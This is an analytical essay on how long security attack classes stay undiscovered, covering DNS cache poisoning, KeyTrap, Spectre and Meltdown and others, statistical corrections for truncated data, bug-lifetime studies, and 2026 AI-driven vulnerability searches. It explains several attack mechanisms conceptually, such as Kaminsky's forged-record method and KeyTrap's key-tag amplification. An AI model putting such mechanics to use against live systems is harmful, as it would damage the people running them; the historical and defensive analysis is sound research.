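In 2008 Dan Kaminsky found a way round the limit. The attacker asks the resolver for names that don't exist, such as 1.example.com and then 2.example.com. The resolver has no stored answer for a new name, so each query immediately starts another race. A false address for 83.example.com would be useless on its own, so each forged reply also includes a record that gives an address the attacker controls for example.com's nameserver. The resolver accepts this record because it concerns the domain being queried. After winning one race, the attacker can answer all of the resolver's later queries about example.com.

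| Port used by the resolver | When a new race can start | Time to an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | Once an hour | about 65 hours |
| Always the same | At once (Kaminsky) | about 7 seconds |
| Random, from 64,000 | At once (Kaminsky) | about 116 hours |

The last two times are from Hubert and van Mook and apply to a domain with a single nameserver. With 2.5 nameservers, the average they give, the attacker must also guess which one the resolver queried, and the times increase to about 16 seconds and 12 days.

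Random ports make each guess 64,000 times less likely to succeed, but this only puts the attacker roughly back where they were when they had one race an hour. An attacker who could send ten times as many forgeries would need about 12 hours instead of 116, although the resolver's operator might notice the flood. Some firewalls and routers also replace random ports with predictable ones.

### The joint patch of July 2008

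Kaminsky told the main suppliers privately, and on 8 July 2008 Microsoft, Cisco, the maintainers of BIND and others released patches that made ports random. Kaminsky wanted to keep the details secret until the Black Hat conference in August. But the researcher Halvar Flake worked them out and posted them as a guess, and a security company then accidentally published a confirmation, eWeek reported. According to Kaminsky's slides, *Black Ops 2008* (2008), the first outsider to find the flaw needed about two days.

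Some specialists thought Kaminsky was getting too much credit. On the day of the patch, an operator who signed as don (2008) wrote that it was "not exactly news" and that BIND had been "pointedly ignoring the issue for quite a while". Much of the method was already in print. Atkins and Austein had explained in 2004 that IDs were easy to guess, that an image link in an email could make a victim's resolver look up any name the attacker chose, and that a forged answer could carry false records about other names. Four months before the patch, *DNS resilience against forged answers* (Hubert and van Mook, 2008) had proposed rules to make forgery harder.

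None of them had pointed out that using a fresh name for every attempt removes the wait between races. In *Exploit for DNS Cache Poisoning*, Bellovin (2008) gave the fairest assessment, that Kaminsky had taken a known concept and done the hard engineering work to make it feasible.

In 2020, researchers from the University of California, Riverside, and Tsinghua University published SAD DNS, an attack that weakened the protection random ports provide. Many systems limit how many error messages they send each second in response to packets for closed ports. By watching when a resolver reached this limit, the researchers could work out which port it was using. They could then guess the ID separately instead of having to guess both correctly at once.

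### KeyTrap, a flaw in the remedy

The complete remedy for forged answers is DNSSEC, an extension of DNS in which a domain's owner signs its records with a secret key and resolvers check the signatures with a public one. A domain can have several keys, so each signature carries a 16-bit tag to show which key to use. Two keys can have the same tag by chance, so the 1999 DNSSEC standard required resolvers to try every matching key to avoid rejecting a genuine answer. A 2013 standard recommended trying every signature too.

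Heftrig, Schulmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Harder You Try, The Harder You Fail*, turned these rules into a denial-of-service attack, which makes a system unusable. The attacker sets up a domain with many invalid signatures and many keys that share a tag, then gets a resolver to look up a name there. The resolver tries every signature with every key, so 100 of each means 10,000 checks. Heftrig and colleagues fitted enough keys and signatures into one response to cause more than 500,000 checks. That response kept BIND busy for 16 hours and Unbound, another popular resolver, for 17 minutes.

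The warnings before KeyTrap were vague. Atkins and Austein wrote in 2004 that checking signatures might make denial of service worse. The 2005 DNSSEC standard, by Arends, Austein and three co-authors, warned that attackers might use up a resolver's resources with overcomplicated chains of signatures. Neither text mentions keys that share a tag. Heftrig and colleagues cite a 2019 talk that did raise that concern, and a bachelor's project whose author looked for an attack and found nothing convincing. That failed search suggests the 2004 and 2005 texts were at best weak hints.

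The lag is between 13 and 24 years, depending on the start date chosen. BIND has contained the vulnerable code since August 2000, but the attack also needs resolvers that check signatures and a domain whose parent is signed. Operators did not sign the root, the top level of DNS, until July 2010, although some national domains had signed earlier. Heftrig and colleagues reported the attack privately in November 2023, and it became public in early 2024.

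Suppliers responded at once by limiting how much work a resolver will do for one answer. A proposed correction in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata*, a list of corrections to internet standards, would change "MUST" to "SHOULD" in the instruction that a resolver try each matching key. Heftrig and colleagues say suppliers can reduce the problem but not remove it, because domains have legitimate reasons to publish several keys.

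### Discovery and belief

| Attack class and start date | First hint | First working attack | General recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP sequence prediction, 1983 | February 1985: less than 2 years | February 1985: less than 2 years | 1996 at the latest: about 13 years |
| DNS cache poisoning, 1985 | April 1989: about 4 years | 1993: about 8 years | early 2007: about 22 years |
| KeyTrap, between August 2000 and July 2010 | 2019 at the earliest: 9 to 19 years | early 2024: 13 to 24 years | early 2024: 13 to 24 years |

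The timeline for DNS cache poisoning starts in 1985, when organisations began registering domain names, rather than in 1983, when DNS was only a design. The coding rule dates general recognition of the attack from when a second group defended against it. Bernstein was the first to use random ports. The makers of PowerDNS, another DNS program, patched it against the attack a year and a half before Kaminsky's publication, according to a message that Vixie quotes. Most resolvers remained unprotected until July 2008, so the rule's date is somewhat too early.

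TCP's suppliers had a description of a working attack for almost ten years before the attack on Shimomura, and they were slow to act because they did not believe the evidence. In the DNS case, by contrast, Vixie's estimate was reasonable for the attack as people then understood it, and Kaminsky's use of new names was a discovery. But defenders did not need to know about Kaminsky's method to stop it. Bernstein's random ports protected against it about eight years before Kaminsky found it, because Bernstein had treated a guessable number as a flaw without waiting for someone to show that guessing was easy.

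Suppliers had a reason to wait. When Vixie and his colleagues finally added random ports to BIND, the change crashed operating systems and firewalls. A supplier that acted on every theoretical warning would break a lot of working software. But the estimate that justified waiting was based on the best attack known at the time, and one new idea cut the time an attack needed from days to seconds.

In a sample of discovery lags, TCP should therefore count as less than two years and DNS as about eight. The remaining 11 years for TCP and 14 for DNS should be recorded as response delays. Users were exposed during both the discovery lag and the response delay, so an estimate of how long a system stays unsafe has to include both.

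## Pooling the timelines and correcting for classes not yet discovered

Researchers have often measured how long individual bugs survive. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), for example, measures the time from the release of the first vulnerable version of a cryptographic library to the release of the patch. Nobody seems to have published a similar measurement for attack classes, which would start when the attack became possible.

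*Reaction to New Security Threat Class* (Elovici and Rokach, 2014) comes closest to pooling these timelines. It gives the years of the first report, first scientific paper and first patent application for five classes, including SQL injection and phishing. The first scientific paper appeared within two years of the first report for all five. The first patent application followed the first report by two to six years for four classes and by 17 years for phishing. But a discovery lag ends at roughly the first report, so these figures describe the response to a class after its discovery. Elovici and Rokach acknowledge that a class may exist long before anyone names it. Even the first report was hard to date. They place the first SQL injection incident in 1996 in their text and in 1998 in their table, citing Forristal's article in Phrack both times.

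### Six more cases

The earlier timelines cover twelve attacks with good documentation, which often means famous ones. To widen the sample, a further case qualifies if a dated public text describes one mechanism that affects products or websites from several independent suppliers, however long or short its lag. These six meet the rule:

- Cross-site scripting (XSS): a website puts a stranger's text into a page, and visitors' browsers run it as a script. Microsoft's *Cross-Site Scripting Security Exposure Executive Summary* (2000) called it a new class of attack.
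- Client-side XSS: the result is the same, but the mistake is in a script that the site sends to the browser. Amit Klein described it in 2005.
- Clickjacking: a malicious page covers something harmless with an invisible frame from another site, so the visitor clicks a button there without knowing it. Researchers demonstrated it in 2008.
- HTTP request smuggling: two web servers in a chain disagree about where a request ends, so part of an attacker's request gets attached to another user's. Segal (2005), in *A new whitepaper by Watchfire*, announced it.
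- Java deserialisation: a program rebuilds objects from data a stranger sent, and rebuilding some of them runs the stranger's commands. Schneider, in *Deserialization Vulnerabilities*, traces it to 2006.
- Hash-collision denial of service: an attacker fills a program's lookup table with entries that all land in the same place, which makes the program extremely slow. Crosby and Wallach, in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, presented it in 2003.

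In *How the Web Tangled Itself*, Stock, Johns and colleagues measured how early client-side XSS was possible. They collected about 660,000 pages from leading sites, preserved with their scripts by the Internet Archive and covering every year from 1997 to 2016. They used a modified browser to trace where text that an outsider could control ended up, then tried attacks on the suspicious pages. Some sites were already vulnerable in 1997, the first year they examined and eight years before Klein's article. Browsers were running scripts on most leading sites by then, so it is safe to assume that ordinary XSS was also possible by 1997 at the latest.

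The other start dates are rougher. Kettle's *HTTP Desync Attacks* links request smuggling to sending several requests over one connection, which became common with HTTP/1.1, a standard published in January 1997. Java acquired serialisation in February 1997, but to run commands an attacker also needs suitable classes in the victim's program, and those may have come later. Clickjacking became possible in about 2000, when Internet Explorer began to support transparent frames. For hash collisions, 1995 is a reasonable estimate, because by then programs behind web forms were storing visitors' input in hash tables.

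### The pooled lags

Each cell gives the year of the event and the lag in years. Dates known only to the year again count as 1 July. A ≥ sign means the true lag may be longer, and a ≤ sign means it may be shorter. Lags are given to one decimal place to make the medians easier to check, though many of the dates are less precise than that.

| Attack class | Start date | First hint | First working attack | General recognition |
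|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | early 1994 | 1998: 4.8 | 1998: 4.8 | 2003: ≤9.3 |
| Rowhammer | mid-2010 | 2014: 3.5 | 2015: 4.7 | 2015: ≥4.7 |
| Buffer overflows | 1972 or earlier | unknown | 1988: ≥16.3 | 1996: ≥24.3 |
| Format strings | 1989 | 1989: under 1 | 1999: 10.2 | 2000: 11.1 |
| Spectre and Meltdown | November 1995 | 2017: 21.7 | 2018: 22.2 | 2018: 22.2 |
| Timing attacks on RSA | December 1989 | 1995: 6.0 | 1996: 6.6 | 2000: ≤10.8 |
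| Cache attacks on cipher tables | 1993 | 1996: 3.0 | 2002: 9.0 | 2008: ≤15.0 |
| RSA padding | 1995 | 1998: 3.0 | 1998: 3.0 | 1999: 4.0 |
| CBC padding | 1996 | 2001: 5.1 | 2003: 6.6 | 2001: 5.4 |
| TCP sequence prediction | 1983 | 1985: 1.6 | 1985: 1.6 | 1996: ≤13.0 |
| DNS cache poisoning | 1985 | 1989: 3.8 | 1993: 8.0 | 2007: 21.5 |
| KeyTrap | July 2010 or earlier | 2019: ≥9.0 | 2024: ≥13.6 | 2024: ≥13.6 |
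| Cross-site scripting | 1997 or earlier | 2000: ≥2.6 | 2000: ≥2.6 | 2000: ≥2.6 |
| Client-side XSS | 1997 or earlier | 2005: ≥8.0 | 2005 to 2013: 8.0 to 16.0 | not dated |
| Clickjacking | about 2000 | unknown | 2008: 8.0 | 2009: 9.0 |
| HTTP request smuggling | January 1997 | 2005: 8.4 | 2005: 8.4 | 2019: ≥22.6 |
| Java deserialisation | February 1997 | 2006: 9.4 | about 2010: 13.4 | 2015: 18.7 |
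| Hash-collision denial of service | about 1995 | 2003: 8.0 | 2003: 8.0 | 2011: 16.5 |
| **Median** | | **5.0** | **8.0** | **13.0** |
| **Range** | | **under 1 to 21.7** | **1.6 to 22.2** | **2.6 to 24.3** |

The medians treat the ≥ and ≤ figures as exact. The median lag to a first working attack is eight years, but five classes took less than five years and at least four took more than thirteen.

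CBC padding could count as a variant of RSA padding, and client-side XSS as a variant of XSS. Merging each pair leaves the median for the first working attack at 8.0 years, lowers the median for the first hint to 4.3 and raises the median for general recognition to 13.3. The rough start dates matter more, because if every 8.0-year lag to the first working attack were two years too long or too short, that median would be somewhere between six and ten years.

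In most of the rows, general recognition came years after the first working attack. Red Hat's *Hash table collisions CPU usage DoS* records that Perl's developers protected their hash tables in 2003. Eight years later, CERT Coordination Center's *Hash table implementations vulnerable to algorithmic complexity attacks* (2011) still warned that some other programming languages had no adequate protection. Kettle says that request smuggling was "mostly ignored for years" because it was reputed to be difficult and to cause collateral damage. XSS was recognized much faster. According to Microsoft's *Happy 10th birthday Cross-Site Scripting!* (2009), the research began in mid-December 1999, and Microsoft and CERT published their warnings together about seven weeks later.

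### Why a sample of discovered classes looks too quick

The table is right-truncated, meaning it leaves out every class that is still hidden. A class that became possible in 2010 and has a lag of 30 years can't be added before 2040. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) illustrates the bias with people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. Someone whose symptoms began on 31 March could be in that sample only if they died within five days, so the sample makes the time from symptoms to death look shorter than it is.

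Suppose 1,000 attack classes became possible ten years ago, and their true lags follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 15 years. In an exponential distribution, a class that is still hidden has the same chance of discovery every year. The number found so far, and the mean lag of those found, are:

```
share found = 1 − e^(−10/15) = 0.487
mean lag of those found = 15 − 10 × 0.513 / 0.487 = 4.4 years
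```

People would know of 487 classes, or 49%, and 513 would still be hidden. Anyone who averaged the known lags would get 4.4 years, less than a third of the true figure. The error shrinks as the classes get older:

| Years since the attacks became possible | Share found | Mean lag of those found |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28% | 2.4 years |
| 10 | 49% | 4.4 years |
| 20 | 74% | 7.8 years |
| 30 | 86% | 10.3 years |
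| 40 | 93% | 12.0 years |

The true mean is 15 years in every row, but comparing the known classes from five years ago with those from 40 years ago would wrongly suggest that researchers had become five times as fast.

### The correction that AIDS researchers used

In the 1980s, researchers wanted to know how long an HIV infection took to develop into AIDS. People infected by a blood transfusion were useful because the date of the transfusion gave the date of infection. However, *Nonparametric Analysis of Truncated Survival-Data, with Application to AIDS* (Lagakos, Barraj and DeGruttola, 1988) explains that nobody knew how many people transfusions had infected. Researchers knew only about those who had already developed AIDS. *Robust inverse probability weighted estimators for doubly truncated Cox regression* analyses one set of these data, which covers 295 people diagnosed between 1982 and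 1986.

Nobody can look up the start date of an attack class before someone has discovered it. Lagakos and colleagues solved the same problem for infections by working backwards in time, from diagnosis to infection. This means comparing each long lag only with cases old enough to have shown a lag of that length.

In a hypothetical example, 45 known classes became possible 20 years ago, and 15 of them took more than ten years to find. Another 60 known classes became possible ten years ago, so all of them took ten years or less. Only the older group could have shown a lag of more than ten years, and in that group the share is 15 out of 45, or 33%. Pooling both groups lowers the share to 15 out of 105, or 14%, because it adds 60 classes that could not have shown such a lag. The method uses both groups for shorter lags, since both provide information about them.

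The full calculation repeats this step for every length of lag, starting with the longest. At each length, D is the number of classes with exactly that lag. M is the number with that lag or a shorter one, counting only classes old enough to have shown it. The estimated share of lags no longer than t years is then:

```
F(t) = (1 − D/M at t+1) × (1 − D/M at t+2) × ... × (1 − D/M at the longest lag)
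```

Correcting for classes not yet discovered barely changes the pooled results. Spectre and Meltdown, which share one of the 18 rows, have the longest lag to a working attack, at 22 years. Rowhammer and KeyTrap are too recent to have shown a lag that long, while the other classes have all had at least 26 years to come to light. Excluding those two rows changes the share with a 22-year lag from one in 18 to one in 16.

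Another approach assumes a shape for the distribution of lags. *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases* uses it for drug side effects, which have the same bias. The correction divides the probability of each observed lag by the probability that a lag starting on the same date would end by the cut-off. With a cut-off of December 2026, fitting a corrected exponential distribution to the 18 lags gives a mean of 10 to 11 years, compared with about 9 without the correction. With so few cases, the data are compatible with a mean anywhere from about 6 to 30 years.

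As applied here, both methods assume that lags have the same distribution whatever year the attack became possible. That is doubtful, since far more people search for vulnerabilities now than in 1983.

### What the correction cannot recover

In the example with 45 older classes, the method shows that a third of the classes found within 20 years took more than ten years to find. It does not show how many classes from that time are still hidden, because the 45 known ones would look the same whether there were none or thousands.

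Seaman and colleagues prove this for right-truncated data in general. If some lags are longer than the longest period of observation, we can estimate the distribution only among lags that fit within that period. The share of lags that fit could in theory be anything from almost none to all.

Assuming that lags follow an exponential distribution lets us estimate the share of classes still hidden. With a mean lag of 10.5 years, people would by now have found about 94% of the classes that became possible 30 years ago, and with a mean of 25 years, about 70%. But these percentages come from extending the curve beyond the data, and a curve that fits every known lag can still be wrong about the unknown ones. In the earlier example, the 487 known classes would have had the same lags even if the other 513 had never existed.

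Seaman and colleagues also warn that delays may fall into two groups, as they would if doctors kept some very ill COVID-19 patients alive on ventilators for a long time. Attack classes could split the same way. Researchers might find most within 20 years, while others stay hidden until someone invents a new kind of measurement or looks at a component everyone had ignored. Researchers would see little sign of the second group in the known lags.

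### The opposite bias: long lags make better stories

A sample of well-documented cases may contain too many long lags, because journalists and historians are more likely to write about a flaw that stayed hidden in nearly every computer for 22 years than about one found after eight months.

This bias could be as large as the one from right truncation. Suppose a class with twice the lag is twice as likely to get into the sample. If the true lags are exponentially distributed, the sample average will then be double the true average. The 18 cases average about nine years, so the true average for discovered classes could be as low as four and a half years.

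The six added cases are a weak test of whether attacks with long lags are more likely to become famous. If that effect were strong, the twelve attacks from the earlier timelines should have longer lags than the six. The twelve have a median of 7.3 years to a first working attack, and the six have a median of about 8. This is some evidence against a large effect, but six cases are few, and one of them, XSS, is well known. Attacks also become famous for other reasons. TCP sequence prediction has the shortest lag in the table, and people remember it largely because of Mitnick's break-in.

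Some very short lags are missing. If designers notice an attack before a feature is built and change the design, the attack never becomes possible on a system in use, so there is no lag to record.

A better sample would take every CERT notice that lists several affected suppliers, in order of date, and work out a lag for each new class. CERT Coordination Center's *Apache Commons Collections Java library insecurely deserializes data* (2015) names Cisco, IBM, Oracle and others as affected and gives 28 January 2015 as the date the problem became public. But it gives no start date, and Schneider traces the first attacks of this kind to 2006, so someone would still have to research both ends of each lag.

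## Comparing with the lifetimes of individual bugs

Eighteen attack classes are too few to show much about how lags are distributed. Individual flaws are far more numerous, and programmers keep dated records of every change to their code, so researchers can measure how long a flaw lasted. But researchers have measured several intervals, and only some resemble a discovery lag.

### From the faulty change to the repair

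In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) collected 5,914 repaired vulnerabilities from 11 open-source projects and estimated the lifetimes of 5,436 of them. They measured each lifetime from the change that introduced the flaw to the last change that repaired it. The mean was 1,501 days (about four years), and the median was about three years. The average was two years in Chromium, the code behind the Chrome browser, and seven years in OpenSSL.

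Tracing a flaw to its origin by hand is slow, so for most of the sample the researchers averaged the dates when programmers had last edited the lines around the repair. They checked this method on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins were already known. It overestimated the average lifetime by only 117 days, but the errors had a standard deviation of more than 900 days. The method is therefore fairly reliable for averages but not for the age of any one flaw.

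The vulnerability lifetimes closely follow an exponential distribution up to about 5,000 days, which covers 98% of them, so programmers were about as likely to repair a ten-year-old flaw in the following year as a one-year-old flaw. The close fit gives some support to using an exponential curve for the class lags too. The mean vulnerability lifetime is 4.1 years, which implies that programmers repair about 70% of vulnerabilities within five years. Researchers find only about 38% of attack classes in that time, based on the estimated mean lag of about 10.5 years.

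Attack classes take longer to come to light than individual bugs, even though a class is present in many products and a discovery in any of them is enough. This is probably because reviewers can look for known kinds of error, such as buffer overflows, but not for a class nobody has described.

But knowing the class does not always make its instances quick to find. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program with more than twenty billion installations, and traces each of its vulnerabilities by hand to the change that introduced it. Stenberg's *A twenty-five years old curl bug* (2024) gave a median lifetime of 2,583 days, just over seven years, for 161 vulnerabilities. His *more views on curl vulnerabilities* (2025) gave a mean of about eight years, close to the nine-year average for the 18 attack classes. These lifetimes are long partly because curl is an old program.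 Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the average lifetime of a project's vulnerabilities closely follows the average age of its code.

The type of error seemed to matter less. Some types lasted longer than others across all 11 projects combined, but the differences were not statistically significant within Linux, Chromium or Firefox alone. The overall differences arose because the projects varied both in their mix of errors and in how long those errors lasted.

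### A claimed speed-up in the Linux kernel

Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, used a much larger sample of 125,183 bugs in the Linux kernel. The mean time from the faulty change to the repair was 2.1 years and the median was 0.7, and 13.5% of the bugs lasted more than five years. The sample includes bugs of every kind, and Qu could link only 158 to an entry in CVE, the public register of vulnerabilities. The kernel vulnerabilities that Alexopoulos and colleagues studied lasted 4.7 years on average. Vulnerabilities may last longer because they can go unnoticed until someone looks for them, while users often run into ordinary bugs and report them.

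Bug lifetimes in Qu's sample differed by type. Race conditions, errors that appear only when operations happen in a particular order, lasted 5.1 years on average, more than twice as long as errors involving null pointers. Qu assigned the types by searching for keywords, so the figures are rough.

Qu also reports that programmers have become much faster at finding bugs, but most of this improvement comes from how bugs got into the sample. Within a year, programmers had found none of the sampled bugs introduced in 2010, 31% of those from 2014, 54% of those from 2018 and 69% of those from 2022.

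Qu dated the bugs from "Fixes" tags, in which the programmer who repairs a bug names the change that introduced it. According to LWN, a news site about Linux development, the tag first appeared in its current form in October 2013. The kernel's instructions to contributors, *Documentation/SubmittingPatches*, described it by July 2014, when Slaby (2014) circulated the new text. A bug introduced in 2010 and repaired within a year was therefore fixed almost two years before the tag existed. Such a bug could hardly enter the sample, so the figure for 2010 would have been about 0% however fast programmers worked. The sample has 1,033 bugs from 2010 and 11,334 from 2018, and the number of mistakes is unlikely to have grown elevenfold.

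The tag was in common use by 2018, but the 2022 bugs had had less time to be found. Qu acknowledges this problem for average lifetimes and treats the share found within a year as a fairer measure, but that share has the same problem because it includes only bugs found so far. In the whole sample, 43% of bugs lasted more than a year and 13.5% more than five. Perhaps a fifth therefore last more than three and a half years, the typical age of the 2022 bugs when Qu collected the data. If a fifth of the 2022 bugs were still hidden, the true share found within a year would be about 55% instead of 69%. The 2018 figure needs a smaller correction of the same kind, which leaves an improvement of only a few percentage points.

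The recent data could also hide part of a real improvement. In *Fixes tags in networking*, error27 (2025) pointed out that many kernel teams now fold a quick repair into the original change, which removes some of the fastest repairs from the data.

Alexopoulos and colleagues found the opposite trend, with average lifetimes rising by about 43 days a year. They grouped vulnerabilities by the year they were fixed, while Qu grouped bugs by the year they were introduced. Both trends can appear even if the chance of discovery never changes. Truncation shortens the recorded lifetimes of recently introduced bugs, because those not yet found are missing from the data. The average lifetime of fixed bugs can rise because a bug can be as old as the code, and the code gets older every year.

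Fuzzers, programs that test software with huge numbers of random inputs, came into wide use on open-source projects around 2016. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected the lifetimes of memory errors in Linux to rise while fuzzers cleared out the old ones, and then to fall. The data up to 2020 showed neither trend.

### Familiarity and secrecy

The chance of discovering a flaw may not be constant in a product's first months. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010), Clark, Frei and colleagues examined 700 releases of 38 popular software packages, comparing the time from release to the first published vulnerability with the time from the first to the second. If the chance of discovery were constant, the first interval would be longer in about half the releases. If people found the easy flaws quickly and then slowed down, it would be longer in fewer than half. It was longer in 431 releases, or 62%.

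Clark and colleagues concluded that attackers need time to become familiar with a system. They also found that 77% of the first vulnerabilities affected earlier versions too, so most were not easy mistakes in new code. They suggest that the first discovery may also give people a method for finding the second, or draw more searchers to the product. Suppliers that announce several flaws in one bulletin would produce the same pattern even if nobody had learned anything. But if familiarity or attention is the cause, a period after release in which no flaws are found is weak evidence of how many the system has.

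RAND, an American research organisation, measured an interval that starts much later. Its 2017 study of 207 exploits held by a private research group, described in Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, timed how long vulnerabilities stayed unknown to the public after the group found them. The average was 6.9 years. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. The calculation allowed for vulnerabilities still secret when the study ended, so it avoids the bias from truncation.

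RAND's figure leaves out the time before a bug's private discovery, but it shows how many years can pass between that discovery and the kind of public date used as the end point for the class lags.

| Source | What is timed | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qu | Linux kernel bug of any kind, from introduction to repair | 2.1 years | 0.7 years |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | Vulnerability in 11 projects, from introduction to repair | 4.1 years | 3.0 years |
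| Stenberg | Vulnerability in curl, from introduction to report or repair | about 8 years | 6 to 7 years |
| Clark and colleagues | Product release to first published vulnerability | not given | 110 days |
| Ablon | Private discovery to public disclosure | 6.9 years | not given |
| 18 attack classes | Attack possible to first public working attack | about 9 years | 8.0 years |

### AI-run searches in 2026

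Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that found the FFmpeg vulnerability, also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. TCP lets a receiver report which stretches of data have arrived, and OpenBSD has kept a list of the gaps since 1998. Its code checked the end of each reported stretch but not the start. Because sequence numbers wrap around at their maximum, a start value far out of range could appear to be both before a gap and after everything received so far. OpenBSD would then delete the only gap on its list, try to attach a new gap to the deleted one, and crash.

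Carlini and colleagues ran the model on OpenBSD a thousand times for less than $20,000, and the runs produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but they note that nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. Repetition alone had not been enough in FFmpeg, where, according to Anthropic, automated tests had run a faulty line five million times without catching the problem.

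Anthropic's models find flaws in open-source software faster than people can check or repair them. By 2 November, the company had listed 37,966 possible vulnerabilities that the models had found (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the affected projects and knew of repairs for 629.

In 2026, curl received security reports twice as fast as in 2025, according to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary*. By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year (Stenberg, *Actual curl rewrites in rust*), while its highest annual total as of mid-2025 was 24. The security company AISLE used AI to find the oldest curl vulnerability yet, which had been in the code since March 2001.

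But many AI reports describe harmless bugs. Anthropic's scanner reported 45 vulnerabilities to curl in November, and the developers accepted five of them, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

The average age of a curl vulnerability was still eight years in March 2026, according to a post by Stenberg under the name bagder. AI may have sped up the search even so, because clearing out old flaws keeps the average high until most of them are gone.

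### The attack on HAWK

Claude Mythos Preview also found a weakness in the mathematics of HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) says an international team that included Leiden researchers developed HAWK. The scheme was a candidate for a US standard and had come through two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher who worked with the model was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

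HAWK relies on the difficulty of finding the transformation that turns one lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, into another. Mathematicians had already proved that an attacker could break such a scheme if they could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice. They had not established whether such a symmetry could be found efficiently in HAWK's lattice, and the model found one. This reduced the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, but they are much weaker than their designers thought.

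HAWK has no discovery lag under the start-date rule, because nobody was using it to protect anything. It is more useful as evidence about expert review. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) stresses that the attack applied well-known tools more thoroughly and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. Experts had evidently not fully explored some of the known methods in two years of review.

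### New classes or old ones found faster

None of these results is a new attack class. The HAWK attack works only on HAWK, and the OpenBSD flaw combines a missing range check with an arithmetic overflow, both long familiar. Most of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic has published are memory errors, and at least three are SQL injections, which Forristal's article described almost 28 years earlier. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that no AI had yet reported a flaw "of a novel kind" to the curl project.

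The closest thing to a new method is the "Möbius Bridge", which the same model devised for attacking a weakened version of AES with seven rounds instead of ten. It avoids having to guess one value with 256 possibilities, and makes the best earlier attack 200 to 800 times faster. But it belongs to a known family of attacks and is still far from practical.

This is only weak evidence that AI can't find new classes, because most of the searches were not designed to find them. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because an existing tool can confirm them automatically. No such tool could have confirmed Spectre, in which every component worked as specified. Qu, who built a model that flags risky kernel changes, warns that the model learned from bugs people had already found and may miss new patterns.

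The models can also share the assumptions of human experts. When Anthropic's researchers first asked for a better attack on AES, the model replied that there was "nothing easy to find; this is the most-studied block cipher in existence". Fogh and Gruss had dismissed the idea of Meltdown for much the same reason in 2016. The AES researcher prompted the model to keep looking for something new, and it produced the Möbius Bridge a few days later.

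## What near-simultaneous discovery says about the timing

No one is known to have found Meltdown in its first 21 years, and then three teams found it in less than six months. If the chance of discovery were the same every year, as the exponential estimate for attack classes assumes, a cluster like this would almost never happen. Several of the people involved have described how it came about.

### The participants' accounts

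Anders Fogh and Daniel Gruss got to know each other by making the same discoveries. In February 2016 Gruss had a program that found the kernel's location in memory using the processor's prefetch instruction, which loads data into the cache ahead of time. According to Gruss, Fogh blogged about the same technique the next day. They wrote it up together, and that August they dismissed the idea that a flaw as big as Meltdown could still be undiscovered.

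Fogh kept coming back to it. According to Gruss's chronology, Fogh discussed speculative execution and kernel memory with Michael Schwarz, another member of the Graz group, on 3 November 2016. Fogh remembers only starting to believe in the attack that autumn, without knowing how it could work, and connecting it to speculative execution around the new year. In February 2017 he told Halvar Flake, who had guessed Kaminsky's DNS method in 2008, and Flake encouraged him. In March he got a first Spectre-style experiment working on his laptop while in the audience at a conference. Soon afterwards he tried to convince the Graz group but failed.

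Jann Horn at Google was not part of these conversations. Davies (2018) reports in *How a 22-Year-Old Discovered the Worst Chip Flaws in History* that Horn began reading Intel's manuals in late April 2017 to check that the hardware could handle some demanding code he had written. He learned that data the processor fetches after a wrong guess stays in its memory, and realised that an attacker might be able to recover it. A colleague, Felix Wilhelm, pointed him to research on how the branch predictor leaks information. Horn saw that an attacker could also use the predictor to steer another program's speculation. He reported his findings to Intel, AMD and ARM on 1 June.

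Horn (2018) explains that his first report contained nothing about Meltdown, although the Taipei Times (2018) says he discovered both Spectre and Meltdown in April. He had discussed direct reads of kernel memory with others and thought they were unlikely to work, so at first he set the idea aside, as Fogh and Gruss also did. He tested it later, and Gruss gives 22 June as the date of both the discovery and the report to Intel.

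Five weeks later, Fogh (2017) described his failed attempt in a blog post, *Negative Result*. His Intel processor kept running instructions after a forbidden read, but the value they received was zero. He wrote that he had nevertheless opened a "Pandora's box". Horn later found that zeros appear when the kernel data is not cached well enough. Horn also found, without knowing why, that his own attack stopped working if he made a system call and then used prefetch instructions. Fogh had done the same to make sure the data was in the cache, which may have prevented him from discovering the attack.

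The other teams finished in the last weeks of the year. Paul Kocher and Mike Hamburg began thinking about speculative execution in early 2017, according to Gruss, and Kocher was discussing it with Daniel Genkin and Yuval Yarom by September. Kocher told Intel about Spectre in December, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Thomas Prescher of the German company Cyberus Technology tested Fogh's published idea in late November and, with his colleague Werner Haas, reported Meltdown to Intel. The Graz group found Meltdown on 3 December and first spoke to Kocher's team on 14 December. Each side was surprised that the other had found a different attack.

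By then the secret was hard to keep. On 27 December an AMD engineer said publicly that the company's processors do not let less privileged code access more privileged data, even speculatively. On the morning of 3 January an outsider posted code that leaked a secret bit from speculative execution, and an hour later he said he could read kernel memory. The researchers published their findings that night.

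### How unlikely the cluster was

Suppose people find a flaw like Meltdown once in twenty years on average, and that the chance never changes. After the first discovery, the chance of two or more further discoveries within six months is:

```
expected number in six months = 0.5 / 20 = 0.025
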